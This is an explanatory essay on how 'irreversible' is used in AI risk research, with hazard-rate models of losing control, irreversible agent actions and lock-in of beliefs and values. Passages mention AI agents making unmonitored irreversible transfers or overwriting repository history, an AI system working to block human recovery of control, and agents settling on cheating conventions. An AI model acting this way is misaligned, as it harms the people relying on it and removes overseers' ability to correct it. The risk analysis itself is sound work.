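People call a failure "irreversible" if it can never end, if their model contains no way for it to end, or if it would take too long to end. Readers often have to guess which meaning applies. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a review of scientific articles, found that 74.7% of those that used the term substantively did not explicitly define it. The review warns that the label may affect how much a society is willing to pay for prevention.

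### A permanent loss

In the strictest usage, an outcome is irreversible only if nobody can ever undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists three such outcomes: the extinction of all humans, a collapse after which the survivors can never rebuild a viable civilisation, and a permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. A collapse that lasts for centuries does not qualify if societies could still rebuild, even if the new civilisation would not resemble the old one.

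"Absorbing States and Long-Lived Metastable States in Stochastic Population Models" argues that not recovering by an arbitrary date does not establish permanence. A study that measured non-recovery by a date should report exactly that. To claim permanence, a study must explain why every realistic route to recovery will stay closed. A low estimated chance of recovery is not enough, because it describes uncertainty about the outcome rather than the outcome itself.

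Under this usage, evidence that a disaster is severe does not count as evidence that it is permanent. The usage also fits the statistics, since no finite record without exits can prove that the exit rate is zero. Its weak point is the word "realistic", because a recovery that would take a billion years on average is possible, but few people would call it realistic. The definition could therefore cover some extremely long-lived metastable states as well as absorbing ones.

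### A final event with a hazard rate

Many risk models assume from the start that catastrophe is permanent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard rate is the rate of moving into that state, and it can change over time. If the hazard rate integrates to H over some period, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H).

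Gan's main scenario covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. It uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, which put the chance of catastrophe over that period at 75% if development continues at full speed. The model has no recovery term, so any loss of control in it is permanent.

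This omission matters only for estimating how much harm follows a loss of control. It doesn't change the 75%, which is the chance of losing control at least once and would be the same if people always regained control a year later.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee model AI agents that write code, trade or make payments. Which safeguards work also depends on whether a failure is permanent. An agent's behaviour can drift towards a limit, and monitors may catch the drift in time to correct it. Separately, an irreversible act can occur at a hazard rate Λ and put the agent in an absorbing set. Examples include sending a wire transfer, executing a trade and overwriting a code repository's history.

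Such an act takes no time in the model, so no monitor can interrupt it. Under any monitoring policy, the probability of at least one such act within time T is 1 − e^(−ΛT). If Λ is 0.001 per day, an agent has a 22% chance of committing one within 250 days. Withdrawing permissions that account for half of Λ would lower the chance to 12%. Nagaraj and Lee point out that trading desks already work this way, by enforcing hard limits before an order goes out.

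The result depends on assumptions about how the agent reaches catastrophe and whether recovery is possible. If the agent drifted over a threshold, monitoring could help. Recovery may also be possible in some cases. A recipient may agree to send back a mistaken transfer, and history erased from one copy of a repository may survive in another. Calling these acts absorbing is reasonable for an agent that can't undo them itself, but less so for a bank or company that has other means of reversing them.

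### A recovery slower than the horizon

Climate scientists define irreversibility relative to a time scale. The United Nations climate panel (IPCC) glossary, *AR6 SYR Annex I*, calls a disturbed state irreversible on a given time scale if recovery by natural processes "takes substantially longer than the time scale of interest". An earlier IPCC report, quoted in The World's *The climate word of the day is ‘irreversible’* (2014), compared the recovery time with the time the system took to reach the disturbed state.

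The same failure can be irreversible under one definition and reversible under the other. Suppose a software fault stops a service within a minute and takes a day to repair. The failure is irreversible under the earlier definition, but reversible under the current one for anyone planning a year ahead. If people lose a skill over 40 years and could regain it in another 40, the loss is reversible under the earlier definition, but irreversible under the current one for a government that plans five years ahead.

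The main advantage of the current definition is that a finite record can provide evidence that a state meets it. If the record contains no exits, the rule of three gives a lower bound on the state's mean lifetime. If that bound is far longer than the horizon, the state is irreversible on that horizon, even if its exit rate is not exactly zero.

The definition's reference to natural processes is awkward when applied to AI. It leaves out deliberate repair, but most systems that contain AI also include engineers, users and governments. A version for AI has to specify whose actions count as part of the system, as well as the length of the horizon.

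### What undoing a failure requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, make the actor explicit. They classify what AI agents do with software tools, and set three requirements for restoring things exactly as they were:

- a full record of the earlier state exists;
- whoever has to restore it already has the authority to do so, without another person's help;
- no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

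An agent that deletes a file may be unable to restore it even though an administrator could. Deleting a message does not undo its disclosure, because people may remember what they read.

Later events can make a simple undo harmful. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a whole file, they recovered the original text but erased changes someone else had made in the meantime. Merging the versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs but left the conflict unresolved where they overlapped.

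Classifying the actions is also difficult. Sufi, with AI assistance, rated 148 tools and agreed with the project's draft labels on only 75. Of the other 73 ratings, 67 were more cautious than the draft. Some disagreements were about who could carry out the recovery, and others were about whether an outsider might have seen the change.

The same questions help to sort larger failures.

| What would undo it | Exit rate without outside help | Example |
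|---|---|---|
| Chance events within the system | Small but positive | An overloaded server whose queue eventually drains |
| Action from outside | Zero, or too small to rely on | Amazon's deleted address records, which operators restored by hand |
| Something that no longer exists | Zero, and outsiders cannot raise it | The loss of the only copy of a record |

A reversible failure can become irreversible. Operators could restore Amazon's records because they still had the information and tools to do so. If they had lost those too, the same fault would have been permanent.

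### Extinction

Human extinction is the clearest absorbing state among the feared outcomes of AI. No humans would remain to reproduce, and no other human population exists to supply immigrants. Sienicki and Sienicki write that people must prevent extinction because rebuilding institutions cannot reverse it.

A population that has lost the ability to reproduce is not yet extinct, and surviving technology might help it recover. Some writers count human descendants or other successors as a continuation of humanity. The end of *Homo sapiens* would still be an absorbing state, but on that view it would not necessarily end everything people value about the future.

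### Bad conventions and false beliefs

A bad convention among language-model agents is usually metastable, as cheating seemed to be in the team experiments. Some sampling settings can reduce the exit rate to exactly zero, but even then an operator can restart the agents, clear their records or change the settings. For the operator, such a failure is irreversible only if its effects have spread beyond the agents.

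*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies false beliefs that people and a language model reinforce in each other. It formally defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, but elsewhere requires only that the belief be dominant and persistent. One of its examples of a false belief on which a population may converge is geocentrism, which dominated astronomy for many centuries before astronomers abandoned it.

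In their model, users measure an unknown quantity and report their beliefs to a language model, which combines the reports and sends back the result. Users treat the answer as independent evidence even though it contains their own earlier beliefs. Let N be the number of participants, including the language model. The model weights each user's belief by λ₁, and each user weights the model's belief by λ₂. A round trip from users to model and back multiplies the weight of old beliefs by

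(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is above 1, old beliefs gain weight exponentially, while new measurements keep arriving at a constant rate. Early errors then outweigh all later evidence, and the probability that the group's belief converges to the truth is zero. With 100 users, λ₁ and λ₂ only need to be slightly above 0.1 for this to happen.

In this model, no chance event can correct the belief, so the lock-in is permanent unless trust changes. At a product of 1.1, a hundred round trips multiply the weight of an early error by about 14,000. If users then trusted the language model less and the product fell to 0.9, that weight would return to its original level after about 90 more round trips.

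The evidence from simulations and real users shows how beliefs converge but doesn't establish whether they can diverge again. In the simulations, 100 agents consulted an authority that learned its views from them, and their beliefs were highly concentrated after 200 rounds. In records of real conversations with GPT models, the diversity of users' messages fell after new versions came out and stayed lower, though in some cases diversity rose over time. Qiu and colleagues also name forces that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and sources of AI capability that do not depend on human opinion. This suggests that the exit rate for a real society is small, and nothing in the data indicates that it is zero.

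### Institutions that repair themselves

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could let an institution pursue the same values for millions of years or more. The institution would store its values digitally, use error correction to keep the copies exact, and spread those copies over many places so that no local disaster could destroy them all. In their view, only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could then interrupt it.

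A calculation shows why error correction is so effective. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption per year, and the institution loses its original values if more than half the copies are corrupt at once. In the last two columns of the table, a yearly check restores the corrupt copies from the majority. The last column also includes a catastrophe that destroys all the copies together, on average once every 10,000 years.

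| Copies | Mean lifetime, no repair | Mean lifetime, yearly repair | Yearly repair and catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83 years | 3,400 years | 2,500 years |
| 11 | 74 years | 2.3 billion years | 10,000 years |
| 21 | 72 years | 3 × 10¹⁶ years | 10,000 years |

Without repair, extra copies do not help, because most of them will be corrupt within about one copy's lifetime. If corrupt copies are repaired, the system fails only when most copies fail in the same year, so its lifetime grows exponentially with the number of copies. The number of copies corresponds to population size, and a catastrophe shared by all copies acts like environmental noise, which extra copies do little to reduce.

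The values are therefore metastable, though their exit rate might be extremely small. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name two exits. Even perfect storage preserves only a description of the values. The institution lasts only if AI systems or people keep acting on that description and remain powerful enough to defeat rivals, and either condition may fail long before the storage does.

The IPCC glossary uses "lock-in" more loosely, for a situation in which past developments determine or constrain future ones. A city built around cars is locked in by this definition, even though it could eventually change.

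### Loss of human control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as a set of abilities, including setting goals, sensing what is happening, deciding and intervening. Losing any of these abilities means losing some control. A company that can no longer tell what its AI agents are doing has lost some control, but it still has a way to regain it if it can shut the agents down.

A total loss of human influence could happen gradually. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people and institutions handing over one decision after another, each for good reasons, until officials have formal authority but no real influence. They count this loss as permanent only if no realistic way to restore human influence remains.

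It is unknown whether the exit rate would be zero if people survived a loss of control over AI. AI systems might break down, come into conflict with one another or change their behaviour, and any of these could provide an exit. An AI system that worked to prevent recovery could make the rate far lower than dependence on AI alone would. But nobody has shown that every exit would be closed, so this kind of loss of control is better described as a state of unknown lifetime than as an absorbing state, which is how Gan's model defines it.

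### A failure that can end in two ways

A long-lived failure can become permanent before anyone recovers from it. Suppose people have lost control of AI, and that they regain it at a rate of 0.02 per year and go extinct at a rate of 0.005 per year. Both rates are invented for illustration.

The total rate of leaving the state is 0.025 per year, so the mean stay is 1/0.025, or 40 years. The probability that an exit is an extinction is 0.005/0.025, or 20%. After t years, the probability that people are still alive and without control is e^(−0.025t). The remaining probability is split 80 to 20 between recovery and extinction.

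| Years since the failure | Recovered | Extinct | Still without control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 4% | 78% |
| 50 | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| 200 | 79.5% | 19.9% | 0.7% |

The mean stay is 40 years whether it ends in recovery or extinction. At a rate of 0.02 per year, recovery would take 50 years on average if extinction were impossible, but extinction removes many of the cases that would have recovered late. Someone who studied only the recoveries would see an average of 40 years and overestimate the recovery rate as 0.025 per year.

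Doubling the recovery rate and halving the extinction rate both lower the chance of extinction from 20% to 11%. However, doubling the recovery rate shortens the failure's mean duration to 22 years, while halving the extinction rate lengthens it to 44.

The 20% applies to a single failure. If control failed again an average of 100 years after each recovery, extinction would follow after an average of five failures. Each cycle would average 100 years with control and 40 without, so the mean time to extinction would be 700 years. Extinction would be certain in the long run, even though people would usually recover from a failure.

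### When recovery gets harder with time

The calculation assumes that recovery is as likely in the fiftieth year as in the first. But people who remember how to run things without AI grow old, and equipment and records deteriorate. If the recovery rate starts at 0.02 per year and halves every 20 years, while the extinction rate stays at 0.005 per year, the chance of extinction before recovery rises from 20% to 61%.

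Recovery would be uncertain even without any risk of extinction. The recovery rates over all future years add up to 0.02 × 20/ln 2, or 0.577, so the chance of never recovering is e^(−0.577), or 56%, even though the rate never reaches zero. A positive exit rate guarantees an eventual exit only if the rate does not fall too fast.

#### Losing and regaining a skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model one way in which recovery becomes harder. Let H be people's skill, from 0 to 1, and D the share of tasks they delegate to AI. Skill changes at the rate

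dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first term represents learning through practice, which is faster for people who already have some skill. The second represents forgetting. Park and colleagues include a constant ε, set to 0.01, so that people with no skill can begin to learn again through education or training. They therefore call a total loss of skill "near-absorbing rather than strictly absorbing".

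The paper's estimate of the recovery time, about 1/(αε), or 100/α, assumes that learning stays at its initial speed. In the paper's equation, however, learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving the equation for people who stop delegating altogether gives much shorter times.

| Skill when delegation stops | Initial learning speed | Time to reach half of full skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.22α | 0.8/α |
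| 0.1 | 0.10α | 2.1/α |
| 0 | 0.01α | 4.6/α |
| 0, with ε = 0 | 0 | Never |

Recovery from no skill takes five or six times as long as recovery from 0.3, but still far less than 100/α. Two other features of the model are more serious obstacles to recovery. Once people delegate everything, nothing in the delegation equation makes them stop. And if ε, which represents education and training, falls to zero, no amount of practice brings the skill back. Education and training depend on teachers and records, which can also disappear.

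*AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, is more optimistic. It describes skill loss through disuse as the easiest of three training problems to correct in principle, because teachers can restore the practice that AI displaced. Assessments also make the decline visible. Restoring practice works as long as some doctors still have the skill and can teach it.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) finds a boundary between learners who keep improving and those who slide into persistent dependence on AI. More capable AI enlarges the region that leads to dependence, even though its help seems beneficial for longer. Intervening before learners cross the boundary can therefore be easier than reversing the dependence afterwards. In Park and colleagues' simulations, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more capability than the baseline.

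### When the distinction changes a decision

#### Whether to wait or take a risk

Suppose someone could end the loss of control at once, but the attempt might cause extinction. If the only aim is to maximise the chance of long-run survival, the acceptable risk depends on what would happen without the attempt.

| Recovery without the attempt | Chance of extinction if people wait | Attempt is better if its risk is below |
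|---|---|---|
| Steady rate of 0.02 per year | 20% | 20% |
| Rate halves every 20 years | 61% | 61% |
| Rate is zero | 100% | 100% |

Someone who wrongly believes that the state has no exit could accept a 90% risk of extinction when waiting carries a 20% risk. The opposite mistake leads people to wait for a recovery that cannot come. The table assumes a single chance to act. Waiting would be worth more if it also gave people time to develop a safer method.

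Caution before a failure is more valuable if the failure would be permanent. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start reduces the chance of losing control from 75% to 40%. If every loss is permanent, the pause prevents a permanent loss in 35 cases out of 100. If 80% of losses end in recovery and the rest in extinction, the pause lowers the chance of extinction by 7 percentage points, from 15% to 8%. It also reduces the chance of spending decades without control.

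#### Whether to invest in recovery

If nothing can undo a failure, only prevention helps. Software backups would be useless after human extinction, but they can help after failures that people survive if someone prepares them in advance. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backups, alternative communications and procedures for working when AI systems are unavailable. These measures can keep the recovery rate from falling and may also stop a smaller failure from spreading.

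The share of catastrophes that prove permanent is a poor measure of whether safeguards work. Suppose 10 of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and 2 of those catastrophes are permanent. A safeguard prevents 6 of the 8 recoverable ones and 1 of the 2 permanent ones. The permanent share rises from 20% to 33%, even though the number of permanent catastrophes halves. Sienicki and Sienicki warn of this effect and advise comparing the total risks.

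#### How much the distant future counts

If a failure causes the same loss every year and ends at rate r, and the decision-maker discounts future losses at rate δ, the expected total equals 1/(δ + r) years of undiscounted loss.

| Recovery rate r, per year | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 years | 10,000 years |
| 0.0001 | 33.2 years | 5,000 years |
| 0.02 | 20 years | 50 years |

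Gan discounts the value of AI services at 3% a year. At that rate, a state that lasts 10,000 years on average is almost as bad as a permanent one. At a rate of 0.01%, the permanent state is twice as bad. People who give the distant future nearly full weight therefore have a reason to care about very small exit rates that most governments and companies could ignore.

The distinction between an absorbing state and a long-lived metastable state matters little if most of the harm happens at the start. Deaths in an AI-caused accident are permanent even if the system responsible can be repaired in an hour. The distinction also matters little if a reset is easy and reliable, as it is for a group of agents in a test environment, because an operator would restart them in either case.
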